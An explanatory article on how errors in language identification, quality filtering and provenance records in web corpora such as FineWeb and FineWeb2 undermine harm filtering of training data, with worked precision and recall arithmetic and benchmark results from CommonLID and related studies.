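# Errors in language labels, quality filters and provenance records, and what they do to safety-oriented curation of training data

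## How web text gets its labels, and which safety decisions rest on them

Large language models learn mostly from web text. Raw web pages make poor training material, so developers first curate the data by extracting the readable text, removing spam and repeated material, and sorting the rest by language. Data curation is mainly meant to make models more capable. Developers also use it to make models safer, because they expect a model to have more trouble producing abuse, weapon-making instructions or a stranger's home address if it never trained on them.

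Web corpora contain billions of documents, so software sorts them. It labels each document with a language, a quality score, a source address, a date and sometimes a licence, and later steps keep, drop or redirect the document according to those labels. Language identification (LID), the automatic assignment of a language label, comes early, and many later steps depend on it, so a mistake there can change how the document is handled from then on.

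### One page's route into a corpus

Most open corpora begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that has been running since 2007. Two corpora from the company Hugging Face show in detail how these snapshots usually become training data. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes FineWeb, which holds 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from 96 snapshots. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes FineWeb's multilingual companion, which holds 20 terabytes of text in 1,868 combinations of language and script.

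Suppose Common Crawl has fetched a page of health advice in Swahili. The archive holds the page's full HTML, but the pipeline first checks only the address and drops the page if the site is on a blocklist of adult sites. If the page passes, a program called trafilatura extracts the main text. Common Crawl also offers ready-made plain text, but it contains a lot of menus and boilerplate, and Penedo and colleagues found that test models trained on it scored worse.

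The next step is to assign a language label. FineWeb uses an identifier that covers 176 languages and keeps a page only if its score for English is 0.65 or higher. About 40% of documents pass. The Swahili page does not, so it is left out of the English corpus. FineWeb2 starts from the 60% that FineWeb rejected and relabels them with GlotLID, an identifier that covers about 1,880 languages.

FineWeb's quality rules are crude. They drop a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. The team chose these rules by training small models on differently filtered data and comparing their scores on tests of common sense and academic knowledge. None of those tests measures harm, so a rule that let through more hate speech would still have been chosen if it raised the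 scores.

Such rules do not carry over from one language to another. Chinese words have far fewer characters than German words, so a single limit on average word length would work badly for one of them. FineWeb2 therefore sets several limits separately for each language, using statistics from that language's Wikipedia or other reference text. It also requires each document to contain at least two of the language's stopwords, the very common words such as "the" in English. The label "Swahili" on our page therefore determines both the limits and the stopword list used to filter it.

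FineWeb and FineWeb2 both remove near-copies with MinHash, which compares short runs of words and groups documents that are roughly 75% alike or more. FineWeb then keeps one randomly chosen document from each group. FineWeb compares pages within one snapshot at a time, while FineWeb2 compares them across all snapshots but only within one language. As a result, FineWeb2 never compares two copies of a page that have different language labels, and both can remain in the dataset. FineWeb2 later repeats documents from the groups that seem to hold the best text, up to ten times each, so any errors in those documents can be repeated in training as well.

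The order of the steps is a little uncertain because the main text of the FineWeb paper puts deduplication before two of the three sets of quality rules, while the datasheet in its appendix lists it after all three. Anyone who wants a document's exact processing history would have to check the team's published code.

Many pipelines also have a harm filter, which is a word list or classifier that removes toxic, sexual or dangerous text. C4, an older English corpus, excludes any page with a word from a list of "bad words", and the corpus Dolma uses rules and classifiers for toxicity. FineWeb relies only on its address blocklist. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge in its datasheet that a significant number of documents in the finished corpus could count as toxic or harmful.

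Each surviving document is stored with a short record. In FineWeb, the record holds an identifier, the snapshot, the page's address, the crawl date, the location of the archive file, the language, the language score and the token count. According to the FineWeb2 dataset card from Hugging Face, the multilingual corpus adds the script, the language classifier's top candidates and the size of the duplicate group. FineWeb's record has no field for author, licence or date of writing.

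### How an identifier reads a page, and what its score means

Identifiers at this scale have to be fast. In *An Open Dataset and Model for Language Identification*, Burchell, Birch and colleagues (2023) timed theirs, OpenLID, at about 9,200 lines a second. Penedo and colleagues judged more elaborate neural networks too slow and expensive for web-scale work. Like most other corpus builders, they use a simple classifier over character n-grams, which are runs of *n* neighbouring characters.

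GlotLID is typical. Kargaran, Imani and colleagues (2023), in *GlotLID*, trained it on runs of two to five characters. The Swahili word *habari* ("news") contains five runs of two letters (*ha, ab, ba, ar, ri*), four of three, three of four and two of five. During training the model learns a list of 256 numbers, an embedding, for each n-gram. To label a text it averages the embeddings of everything in it into one list, *x*. Each language *l* has its own learned weights, *w<sub>l</sub>*, and the model turns the match between text and weights into a probability:

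P(*l* | *x*) = exp(*w<sub>l</sub>* · *x*) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*w<sub>k</sub>* · *x*)

The denominator sums over every language the model has a label for. The most probable language becomes the label, and its probability becomes the confidence score. If the score falls below a chosen threshold, the user can treat the text as undetermined.

A score of 0.8 for Swahili would mean an 80% chance that the page is in Swahili if the model were perfectly calibrated and the page resembled its training text. Kargaran and colleagues call GlotLID's calibration acceptable, but the web differs from the training set in ways that matter. The probabilities must add up to one across the languages the model knows, so a text in an unknown language still receives a best guess, often a closely related language. The model may also split the probability for a clean text between two very similar languages it knows,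 so that the text scores low on both.

The mix of languages differs too. To keep small languages represented, GlotLID's builders drew training sentences in proportion to each language's share of the data raised to the power 0.3. If one language has a thousand times as much data as another, this shrinks the gap to about eightfold (1,000<sup>0.3</sup> ≈ 7.9). Small languages therefore make up a far larger share of the training sentences than of the web, and the score does not correct for this.

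Low scores can still help identify wrong labels. GlotLID's training data for Cherokee lacked the Cherokee syllabary, the script in which much of the language appears. On sentences in that script, the model spread its probability almost evenly over several other scripts, including Chinese, Japanese and Thai. With no threshold, it labeled many of those sentences as Mandarin. A threshold would have caught much of this mislabeling, because no candidate had a high score.

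### Where FineWeb2 draws the line

Earlier corpora used one threshold for every language: 0.7 in mC4, 0.5 in CC-100. Penedo and colleagues set a separate one for each, from the scores of all the documents with that language's label:

threshold = max(0.3, min(0.9, median − standard deviation))

If five documents score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.25, the median is 0.80 and the standard deviation is about 0.25. Subtracting the second from the first gives a threshold of roughly 0.55, so the rule removes the document that scored 0.25. The rule also keeps every threshold between 0.3 and 0.9, which matters for languages with unusual scores. A median of 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.25 would give 0.10, which the rule raises to 0.3, and a median of 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.04 would give 0.95, which it lowers to 0.9.

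The rule sets the threshold at 0.9 for Russian and Thai, about 0.82 for French, and the minimum of 0.3 for Swahili. The 0.3 threshold still removes 64% of the documents that GlotLID had labelled Swahili. A fixed threshold of 0.7 would have removed at least 70%.

The team tested the rule by training models on data cut at different thresholds in nine languages. The rule picked a threshold in or right next to the best-scoring range for seven of them, but not for Chinese or Hindi. For Swahili, cutting at 0.3 raised the average test score from 8.8% to 10.9%. That suggests much of the discarded text was of little use, but benchmark scores don't measure how much genuine Swahili was discarded with it. The thresholds are tuned for model capability, and the team did not test whether they also suit a later harm filter.

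### Counting the errors

Four measures describe how well a label works, all calculated from the same table of counts. For example, a set of 10,000 web pages might include 1,000 that are really in Swahili.

| | Really Swahili | Not Swahili | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Labelled Swahili** | 900 | 90 | 990 |
| **Labelled something else** | 100 | 8,910 | 9,010 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

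Precision is the share of pages with the label that should have it (900 / 990, or 91%). Recall is the share of pages receiving the label among those that should have it (900 / 1,000, or 90%). The false positive rate is the share of pages receiving the label among those that should not have it (90 / 9,000, or 1%). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here about 0.90. Published F1 scores are usually macro-averages, which give every language equal weight regardless of how much text it has.

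Recall and precision affect safety differently. If a developer has a harm filter built for Swahili, recall determines how much of the Swahili text reaches it, and the 100 missed pages do not. Precision determines how much of the text that reaches the filter is Swahili. An F1 score combines the two, so it doesn't show which one is low.

False positive rates need care because a small rate per language can add up to many mislabelled sentences. Burchell and colleagues report an F1 of 0.93 and a false positive rate of 0.033 for OpenLID across 201 languages. The false positive rate must be a percentage, because 0.033 is impossible as a fraction. Their test set has equal numbers of sentences per language and each sentence gets one label, so each mistake is a false positive for only one language. Even if every label were wrong, the average rate could not exceed 1/200, or 0.005. Over 200 possible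 wrong languages, an average rate of 0.033% comes to between 6 and 7 mislabelled sentences in every hundred.

### What safety decisions ask of the labels

The most obvious use of language labels is in removing harmful text. A blocklist of web addresses works without them, but it misses harmful pages on ordinary sites. Filters that work on the text itself depend on its language. A list of English slurs won't catch Swahili slurs, and it may remove harmless text in a language where one of the listed words is an ordinary word. Developers who filter several languages therefore use the language label to route each document to the filter for that language, or to none if no such filter exists.

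Labels also help developers respect the people behind the text, who may have refused its use, attached licence terms or never meant their personal details to spread. FineWeb replaces email addresses and public IP addresses, which a pattern search can find in any language, but that search cannot find names or home addresses. The corpus as a whole carries an open licence, ODC-By. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *fineweb 2* (2025), a catalogue entry from the Danish government's digital agency, lists FineWeb2 under the same licence and points to information on personal data and opting out. The licence covers the collection but does not settle the copyright in each page, and a developer who wants to know a particular page's terms has little information beyond its URL.

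The third use comes after training, when a model repeats a dangerous falsehood or a private detail and its developer may want to find the documents it learned this from, remove them and look for others from the same source. This depends on the stored record, which deduplication makes less reliable. Deduplication keeps a random copy of the text, so the recorded address may belong to a site that copied it, with no mention of the original publisher. Site owners could search the corpus for their own site, find nothing and still have their text in it. The stored date is when the crawler fetched the page, which may be years after someone wrote it.

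### Three fates of a mislabelled document

If the Swahili page's language label is wrong, the page may be dropped because its score is too low or because the corpus doesn't include the language it was assigned. Text in languages that have no label of their own regularly faces this problem. Penedo and colleagues note that an identifier will cause such text to be either removed or filed under another language. Dropping a document cannot put harmful text into a model, but it disadvantages speakers of the language, whose writing goes missing from the training data.

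The page may instead go to the wrong filter. This happened in FineWeb2 with Dagbani, a language with about a million native speakers and very little web presence. After language filtering, the team had two terabytes of text labelled Dagbani, most of it in English and German. The stopword rule should have removed this text but removed very little of it. The team had compiled the Dagbani stopwords from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where editors often paste in English articles to translate later, so the list was full of English words. After the team cleaned the source and rebuilt the list, the same rule removed more than 99% of the text.

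Language identifiers are often trained on Wikipedia too, and the team suspects that the same untranslated articles caused the wrong Dagbani labels. If so, the label and the check shared a flaw, and their agreement was very weak evidence that the label was correct. Other checks could fail in the same way. Many other languages also had English words in their stopword lists.

The remaining possibility is that the page enters the corpus with no harm filter at all. In a pipeline with a good harm classifier for English and none for Dagbani, an English page with instructions for making a poison would skip the classifier if it were mislabelled as Dagbani. This follows from routing pages by language label. The Dagbani episode does not demonstrate it, because FineWeb2 filters for harm only by web address and would have treated the page the same way under either label.

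In an English-only pipeline, labelling errors mostly cause English pages to be discarded. Some foreign text will get a high English score and go through filters that were not made for it, but a mislabelled English page has no other collection to end up in, so it can't bypass the English filters that way. A multilingual pipeline creates many such collections and fills them from the pages that the English pipeline discarded. FineWeb2 began with the pages that FineWeb rejected, so all the English in its Dagbani corpus had already failed FineWeb's 0.65 test. An English-only project would have discarded those pages, but FineWeb2 kept them under the Dagbani label.

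## Why an accurate classifier can still produce a mostly wrong corpus

A language identifier that rarely makes mistakes can still fill a rare language's corpus with pages in other languages, because those pages are so much more common. For example, a language might make up 1 in 100,000 web pages, and the identifier might have a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.01%. Among 100 million pages, 1,000 are in the language, and the identifier finds 950 of them. It also mislabels 0.01% of the other 99,999,000 pages, or about 10,000, as being in the language. The corpus has about 10,950 pages, of which about 9% are in the language.

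### Precision depends on how common the language is

Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, give the general formula. If *x* is the language's share of all pages, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *xr* / (*xr* + (1 − *x*)*f*)

The numerator is the share of all pages that get the label and deserve it. The denominator adds the share that get it wrongly.

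The same formula is easier to read as odds. Before the classifier labels a page, the odds that it is in the language are *x*/(1 − *x*), and a positive label multiplies those odds by *r*/*f*. In the example, *r*/*f* is 9,500, but the odds start at 1 to 99,999, so they rise only to about 1 to 10.5. A precision of 90% would require a false positive rate of about one in a million.

With the same illustrative recall and false positive rate, precision varies enormously with the language's share:

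| Share of pages in the language | Precision |
|---|---:|
| 1 in 2 | 99.99% |
| 1 in 200 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9% |

A test set with equal numbers of sentences in 200 languages corresponds to the second row. On that test, the identifier would have an F1 score of about 0.96 for a language whose web corpus is 91% in the wrong language. Caswell and colleagues found the same problem in practice. Their identifier had a median F1 score of 96.8% on test data, but human judges found that only about 5% of the text in many of the smaller web corpora was in the right language.

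Kargaran and colleagues reproduced the effect by changing only the mix of languages in a test set. On a balanced set, 91% of the sentences that GlotLID labelled as Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, were correct. They then copied the Tibetan sentences 100 times to imitate a language with far more text. The 103 sentences wrongly labelled Dzongkha became 10,300, and precision fell to 9%. For common languages, a realistic mix raises precision. Spanish had a precision of 34% on another balanced set, which rose to 99% when the set contained a realistic surplus of Spanish.

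### Both inputs are uncertain

The false positive rate in the formula is an average over all other text, so it also depends on how much of that text is in each language. Suppose an identifier mistakes 2% of sentences in one closely related language for the rare one and makes no other false positives. In a balanced test of 200 languages, its false positive rate is 0.01%. If the related language makes up 40% of the web, roughly as English does, the rate on web text is 0.8%, and precision in the example drops from 9% to about 0.1%. Caswell and colleagues therefore recommend measuring false positives against the web's major languages in particular. Nigerian Pidgin is hard to distinguish from English because a formal sentence can be identical in both.

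Some false positives have nothing to do with related languages. The letters *essa* are very common in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, and they also occur in the English word "essay". Half of Caswell and colleagues' Oromo crawl consisted of English sentences that contained "essay" at least three times. Their Varhadi corpus was mostly badly decoded PDFs. A test set of clean sentences contains very little text like this, so the false-positive rate measured on it leaves out most of these errors.

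The language's true share is uncertain too. Common Crawl publishes language statistics for its archive, but they come from another identifier, CLD2, which can identify 160 languages. A rare language's published share can therefore consist largely of false positives. In the opening example, the identifier would assign 10,950 of 100 million pages to the language, eleven times the true number. Using that share in the formula would give an expected precision of 51% instead of 9%. Subtracting the expected false positives doesn't help much, because if the false positive rate were 0.011% instead of 0.010%, they would exceed the whole count.

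An identifier also has a built-in estimate of each language's frequency, usually from its training data. Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?*, use invented numbers to show why no single estimate works well. They give English 40% of all text and a rare language one millionth. Even if a text fits the rare language a hundred times better, English remains 4,000 times more probable, so the identifier almost never finds the rare language. Training on a more balanced mix fixes this but brings back the large number of false positives.

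Dent and colleagues suggest using context instead, such as the region or website a text comes from. This raises *x* in the formula. If an identifier were run only on sites where 1 page in 100 is in the language, precision in the example would be 99%. That assumes the false positive rate stays the same, but it may rise because related languages are often more common on those sites too. CLD2 accepts hints such as the web address, but newer identifiers like GlotLID cannot easily do so. Penedo and colleagues used some context at a later step. If a page labelled Nigerian Pidgin failed a word-list check, they kept it when its address contained a term such as "naija" or ".ng".

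### What a routed harm filter misses

For safety, the more pressing concern is how many harmful documents never reach a filter that can recognise them. With separate filters for different languages, a harmful document has to pass three hurdles before the pipeline removes it. Its language needs a filter, the identifier has to send it there, and the filter has to catch it. If *c* is the share of harmful text in covered languages, *q* the share of that text routed correctly and *s* the filter's recall on what it receives, then

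overall recall = *c* × *q* × *s*

Suppose 90% of harmful documents are in languages that have a filter, language labels send 95% of those to the right filter, and the filters catch 98% of the harmful documents they receive. Together, these steps remove about 84% of harmful documents. Of a million harmful documents, 100,000 are in languages without a filter, 45,000 are sent to the wrong place, and the filters miss 17,100 of the rest, so about 162,000 stay in the corpus. A filter that saw every document and caught 98% of the harmful ones would leave 20,000.

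Filter errors account for little of this. Perfect filters would save 17,100 documents, perfect routing about 44,000, and extending the same routing and filters to every language about 93,000. A developer who tests only the filters would therefore see the smallest part of the problem.

The 84% figure assumes that text keeps its place in the corpus when it misses its filter. Pipelines differ here. FineWeb drops the pages that fail its English threshold, but *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline that sends such pages to a multilingual collection instead. A more general formula allows for both:

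overall recall = *c*[*qs* + (1 − *q*)*m*] + (1 − *c*)*u*

Here *m* is the share of misrouted harmful text that the pipeline removes anyway, and *u* is the same share for text in uncovered languages. With the other illustrative values unchanged, the results are:

| What the pipeline does | Harmful documents left | Overall recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keeps misrouted and uncovered text | 162,100 | 84% |
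| Drops misrouted text only | 117,100 | 88% |
| Drops uncovered text only | 62,100 | 94% |
| Drops both | 17,100 | 98% |

Dropping both leaves less harmful text than a universal filter would, but it also removes harmless text. If harmless text has the same mix of languages and the same routing errors, 14.5% of it is lost, including everything in the uncovered languages. A filter for the wrong language may still detect a borrowed slur or a chemical name. If such filters caught half of the misrouted documents, about 140,000 documents would remain instead of 162,000.

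### When the same text fails several checks

Multiplying the three numbers also assumes that routing errors and filter errors are unrelated, but they are probably related because short, misspelled, mixed-language or dialect text is hard for both classifiers. This makes little difference to overall recall as long as the 95% and 98% are true averages for harmful text. A document that would fail both checks can only be lost once, so overlapping failures slightly reduce the loss. However much the errors overlap, overall recall in the example stays between 83.7% and 85.5%.

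Averages measured on other kinds of text can overstate how much harmful text gets removed. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of ordinary text is messy in these ways. The identifier routes 99% of clean text correctly but 79% of messy text, and the filter catches 99.5% and 92%, respectively. Those figures average out to the same 95% and 98%. But if 60% of harmful text is messy, overall recall falls to 75% and about 253,000 harmful documents stay in the corpus. Online abuse is often short and full of slang, so an error in this direction is plausible, though its size here is invented.

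Correlation does far more damage to backup checks. Two filters that each miss 10% of harmful documents would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but still 10% if they failed on the same documents. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proposes a discount for a similar problem, in which several language models judge the same answer. If *n* judges agree and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, their agreement gets the weight

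√(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*))

Four independent judges get a weight of 2. With a correlation of 0.5 the weight is about 1.26, and with a correlation of 1 it is 1, the same as for a single judge.

Language identifiers also make correlated errors. In *OpenLID-v3*, Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) accepted a label only when GlotLID and their new version of OpenLID agreed. This rule produced the fewest false positives on all three of their general benchmarks, but it worked much less well on parliamentary speeches in Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian. OpenLID-v3 gave the Bosnian label to 22% of the sentences from other countries' speakers, and GlotLID gave it to 26%. If their errors had been independent, both would have given it to about 6% of those sentences, but both gave it to 14%. Only 13% of the sentences that both identifiers labelled Bosnian came from Bosnian speakers, hardly better than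 the 12% for OpenLID-v3 alone. Some of these sentences are equally good Bosnian and Croatian, so not every mismatch is a mistake.

Requiring the two identifiers to agree also lowers recall. For Serbian in Latin script, it raised precision from 95% to 98% but cut recall from 54% to 29%. On a set of Twitter users writing in the three languages, the identifiers never agreed, so the combined system labelled none of the users.

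A second check is more useful if it works differently from the first. Caswell and colleagues checked the output of their character-based identifier against lists of whole words. The Oromo list, for example, does not include "essay". Word lists do little to separate Nigerian Pidgin from English, because the two share so much vocabulary.

### Moving the threshold

Raising an identifier's confidence threshold lowers both false positives and recall. On FLORES-200, a test set of translated sentences, moving GlotLID's threshold from 0 to 0.5 cut its average false positive rate by about two-thirds, while its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.89. That is a good trade on the test set, but a very rare language's corpus would still be mostly wrong. If the false positive rate in the opening example fell from 0.01% to 0.003% and recall fell to 90%, precision would rise only from 9% to 23%.

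The effect on safety depends on what the pipeline does with low-scoring text. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts correct routing in the million-document example from 95% to 85%. If the pipeline keeps the rejected text without filtering it, the number of harmful documents left rises from 162,000 to about 250,000. If the pipeline drops that text, the number falls slightly, from 117,000 to 115,000, but this also removes another 9% of the harmless text.

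With a harm filter, lowering the threshold removes more documents. The table below uses illustrative figures for a billion documents, a million of them harmful.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Good documents deleted | Harmful documents kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 70% | 0.03% | 0.3 million | 300,000 |
| Medium | 90% | 0.3% | 3 million | 100,000 |
| Low | 98% | 2% | 20 million | 20,000 |

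Lowering the threshold from high to medium deletes about 13 good documents for each additional harmful one, and lowering it from medium to low deletes about 210. At the low threshold, only about 5% of the deleted documents are harmful, for the same reason that the rare-language corpus was mostly wrong.

Whether it is worth deleting 210 good documents to remove one harmful one depends on how much harm that document would do. If keeping a harmful document is *K* times as bad as deleting a good one, a developer should delete every document whose probability of being harmful is above 1/(1 + *K*). For *K* = 200, that is about 0.5%. This rule works only if the filter's scores are accurate probabilities, and a filter whose scores are accurate in English may be inaccurate in Swahili.

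Developers have favoured recall in some filters and precision in others. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which tests how text about AI affects a model's behaviour, used a keyword filter that deliberately favoured recall. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, and the paper calls this approach probably unsuitable for production. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which tests filters for dangerous knowledge, includes one that favours precision. It sends documents with at least two blocked terms to a classifier, which can clear them. This saves good documents but lets more harmful ones through, because a document must fail both stages to be removed.

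Sometimes no threshold makes a filter precise enough. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) examines filters that delete training problems too similar to test questions. The study set a precision target of 90% in advance, and none of the similarity thresholds it tested reached that target. At a threshold of 0.80, 52 of 59 sampled deletions were mistakes. Stricter thresholds generally did better, but the error rate rose from 20% at 0.95 to 25% at 0.98.

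Removing unwanted text in smaller pieces can preserve more useful knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping biology, as a harmless stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge. They varied the filter threshold to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a model at each setting. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering individual tokens did less damage to biology knowledge than filtering whole documents. A document filter has to either discard a long biology article to remove one medical passage or keep the passage to save the article.

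## Benchmark tests of language identification

The recall and false positive rates in the examples above were mostly invented. Benchmarks measure real ones by running identifiers on texts whose language people know. For years, most of these texts were clean translations, such as those in FLORES-200 or those of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the best identifiers rarely mislabel. Few test sets included the menus, slang and long lists of names that web pages also contain.

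*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used language identifiers on web text that speakers of each language had labelled by hand. The dataset, also called CommonLID, came out in January 2026 and has 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties.

### Choosing and labelling the lines

Pages in a rare language are too scarce for its speakers to find by reading random web pages, so the team used existing identifiers to find candidates. They ran fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID on two Common Crawl snapshots and took up to 1,000 documents per language from each combination of identifier and snapshot, for a maximum of 6,000 per language. They added up to 4,000 more from MADLAD-400, an older web corpus whose builders had used a different kind of identifier.

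More than eighty volunteers, mostly language-technology researchers, then picked a language they knew and highlighted the parts of each document in that language. The team used these highlights to label each line with its main language. They dropped lines of fewer than ten characters and, for most languages, lines that another identifier labelled as English. They also checked about 100 lines of each language by hand.

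This sampling probably makes the test too easy. A Swahili page that every identifier mislabeled would not appear among the Swahili candidates, so the test largely lacks the text that identifiers miss most completely. Recall on the remaining text is likely to be too high. The three identifiers used to select the Common Crawl documents are also among the eight tested, and the team acknowledges that this may have skewed the results. Removing short lines also took out some of the hardest cases.

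The number of lines varies widely by language. Uzbek has 43,189 and English 27,461, while Polish and Irish have one each. Because the scores are macro-averages, one line of Polish can change an identifier's overall score by almost one point out of 100.

### Clean text and web text

The team ran the same identifiers on five other test sets: FLORES+ (a newer version of FLORES-200), the Universal Declaration, Bible translations, social media posts, and SmolSent, a set of professionally translated web sentences. The table gives macro-averaged F1 scores out of 100, with the number of languages averaged in brackets.

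| Identifier | FLORES+, covered languages | CommonLID, covered languages | CommonLID, all 109 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GlotLID | 96.5 (204) | 68.6 (96) | 60.4 |
| CLD2 | 87.8 (105) | 79.3 (68) | 49.5 |
| fastText | 92.2 (182) | 72.6 (74) | 49.3 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 (193) | 68.0 (76) | 47.4 |
| FUN-LangID | 86.2 (165) | 57.8 (86) | 46.4 |
| Franc | 80.4 (160) | 61.3 (70) | 39.3 |
| CLD3 | 71.5 (78) | 66.2 (55) | 34.3 |
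| AfroLID | 67.9 (49) | 43.5 (23) | 9.2 |

Every identifier scores lower on CommonLID than on FLORES+. GlotLID's score drops by 28 points, although part of the drop may be due to the different languages in the two sets. GlotLID does better on social media posts than on web lines, scoring 85.8 on posts across 62 languages.

Some high scores on other test sets come from testing identifiers on text like their training data. GlotLID scored 93.0 on Bible translations in 927 languages, but for many of the rarer languages its training data is mostly the Bible. Franc, which compares three-character sequences, had the best score on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but its developer built it from translations of the Declaration.

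The last column gives an identifier a zero for every language it doesn't cover. GlotLID averages 68.6 on the 96 varieties it covers, which falls to 60.4 over all 109 when the other 13 count as zeros. Common Crawl (2026) was using this lower figure when it reported that the best of the eight systems reached only 60 on CommonLID.

### Comparing identifiers that cover different languages

The middle column doesn't show that CLD2 is more accurate than GlotLID, even though CLD2 has the highest score there. CLD2's average covers 68 languages and GlotLID's covers 96, and the extra ones are probably harder. If GlotLID covered all of CLD2's 68 languages and matched its score on them, an average of 43 on the other 28 would still lower GlotLID's overall score to 68.6. CLD2 also has fewer labels, so it has fewer wrong ones to choose from.

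An identifier's rank can depend on which languages are included in its average score. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested eight identifiers on five sets of text, including tweets and children's stories. LangDetect, an older program that supports few languages, came last with an average F1 of 41.9. When each identifier was scored only on the languages it supports, LangDetect came first with 91.3, ahead of GlotLID at 89.4. The second ranking might suit someone who needs to label only French and German pages, but a corpus builder has to handle every language on the web.

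Ortiz Suarez and colleagues' fairest comparison uses only the 76 languages that seven of their identifiers share, which removes the effect of coverage. They left out AfroLID, which specialises in African languages and has only Afrikaans in common with the rest. GlotLID was clearly ahead with 91.6, while CLD2 scored 84.7, OpenLID-v2 scored 78.5 and CLD3 came last with 61.6.

However, the 76-language scores pool all six test sets, including the clean translations, so they do not show whether GlotLID or CLD2 is better on web text in the languages they share. CLD2 was also about fourteen times as fast, labelling 43,735 samples a second to GlotLID's 3,127.

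Newer identifiers have improved on these results. *What Language is This?* (Meister, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) presents UniLID, which learns how common each word fragment is in each language and picks the language in which the whole text is most probable. It scored 72.2 on CommonLID. Pleias' *CommonLingua* (2026) describes a very small neural network that reads raw bytes and covers 334 languages. In Pleias' own test, it scored 78.8 and GlotLID scored 67.3 under the same rules. *ConLID* (Foroutan, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain of 3.2 points for low-resource languages on text unlike the training data.

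The first two scores are not directly comparable, because Pleias merged some equivalent language labels and left out one language. None of the scores measures the share of mislabeled text in a corpus, because that share depends on how common each language is, and CommonLID has more Uzbek than English.

### Large language models as identifiers

Large language models can also identify a text's language. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tried four OpenAI models on about 15,000 samples from the six test sets, giving them instructions but no examples.

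| Model | 76 core languages | African languages | 1,351 languages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GlotLID | 93.5 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5 | 91.8 | 66.6 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4o | 89.0 | 57.3 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.4 | 55.1 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 43.6 | 48.5 |

GPT-5 came within two points of GlotLID on the core languages but was 24 points behind on the African ones. The paper's text puts the latter gap at 30%, but its scores give 24 points. Some of the gap may be due to the test, because the pooled text for many rare languages is largely biblical and GlotLID was trained on the Bible. GPT-5 may have been trained on the same translations, but not to label their language. The test also has only about eleven samples per language across the 1,351 languages.

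These results date from January 2026, and language models have improved since. GPT-5 already scored nine points higher than GPT-4o on African languages. Later tests of UniLID and CommonLingua on CommonLID compared them only with other dedicated identifiers, and no comparable test of newer language models seems to have appeared. Labelling billions of pages with a large model would still be very expensive, but a developer could use one to check a small corpus.

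### Close relatives and dialects

Many errors occur between languages that share most of their words. For *CHALIS*, Tichý and Libovický (2026) collected sentences that are correct in two languages, such as *Je to obrovský problém* ("It is a huge problem"), which is both Czech and Slovak. They searched news and Wikipedia text for sentences containing only words common in both languages, then asked native speakers and advanced students to check the best candidates.

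Identifiers have to choose one language for a sentence that is valid in two, and most favoured the bigger language. Of 655 sentences valid in both Czech and Slovak, OpenLID labelled 91% as Czech and GlotLID 83%, although fastText labelled 62% as Slovak. GlotLID labelled 97% of the shared Portuguese and Galician sentences as Portuguese and 2% as Galician. Both labels are correct for each sentence, but a Galician corpus built from GlotLID's labels would lose nearly all of the shared ones. The sentences average only six to eight words, and a full page would usually contain something that identifies the language.

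Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian are harder still. People write Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, but OpenLID-v2 had a label only for Cyrillic Serbian. In HPLT 3.0, a large web corpus built using that identifier, about half of the text labelled Bosnian was Serbian in Latin letters. Fedorova and colleagues added the missing label in OpenLID-v3, which still recognised only 31% of the Serbian speakers in a set of Twitter users. A harm filter applied only to text labelled Serbian would miss most of those users' posts.

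Fedorova and colleagues also read samples of the errors that both OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID made on parliamentary speeches. About a fifth of the passages contained nothing a reader could use to identify the language. Another fifth or so contained clear signs of the language, which the identifiers missed. Spelling is one such sign. The word for "milk", for example, is *mleko* in standard Serbian and *mlijeko* in Bosnian and Croatian. The identifiers often gave more weight to shared vocabulary than to spelling.

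A good average score can hide these problems. OpenLID-v3's precision for Danish was 99% on FLORES+ but 82% on a test set for distinguishing the Scandinavian languages, although both sets contain clean text.

The same problem is worse for dialects. Meister and colleagues tested 14 regional varieties, including American and British English and the French of four countries. UniLID had an average F1 of 0.72 and fastText 0.53. FastText scored zero for Croatian, Bosnian and Montenegrin, which had little training data in this test. Mistaking British for American English does no harm if both go to the same filter, and for similar reasons Fedorova and colleagues merged eight Arabic dialects under one label. But nobody can then use that label to check whether a harm filter works equally well on Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic.

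### Mixed languages

Many people switch languages within a sentence, but most identifiers assign a single label. Ojo and colleagues collected naturally mixed sentences in ten language pairs, took each identifier's two most probable labels, and counted a success only if both were right. OpenLID scored highest, with 16% on Basque and Spanish. GlotLID scored 10% on English and Indonesian, 0.05% on English and Tamil, and 0% on English and Hindi. The identifiers often found one of the two languages, usually the dominant one.

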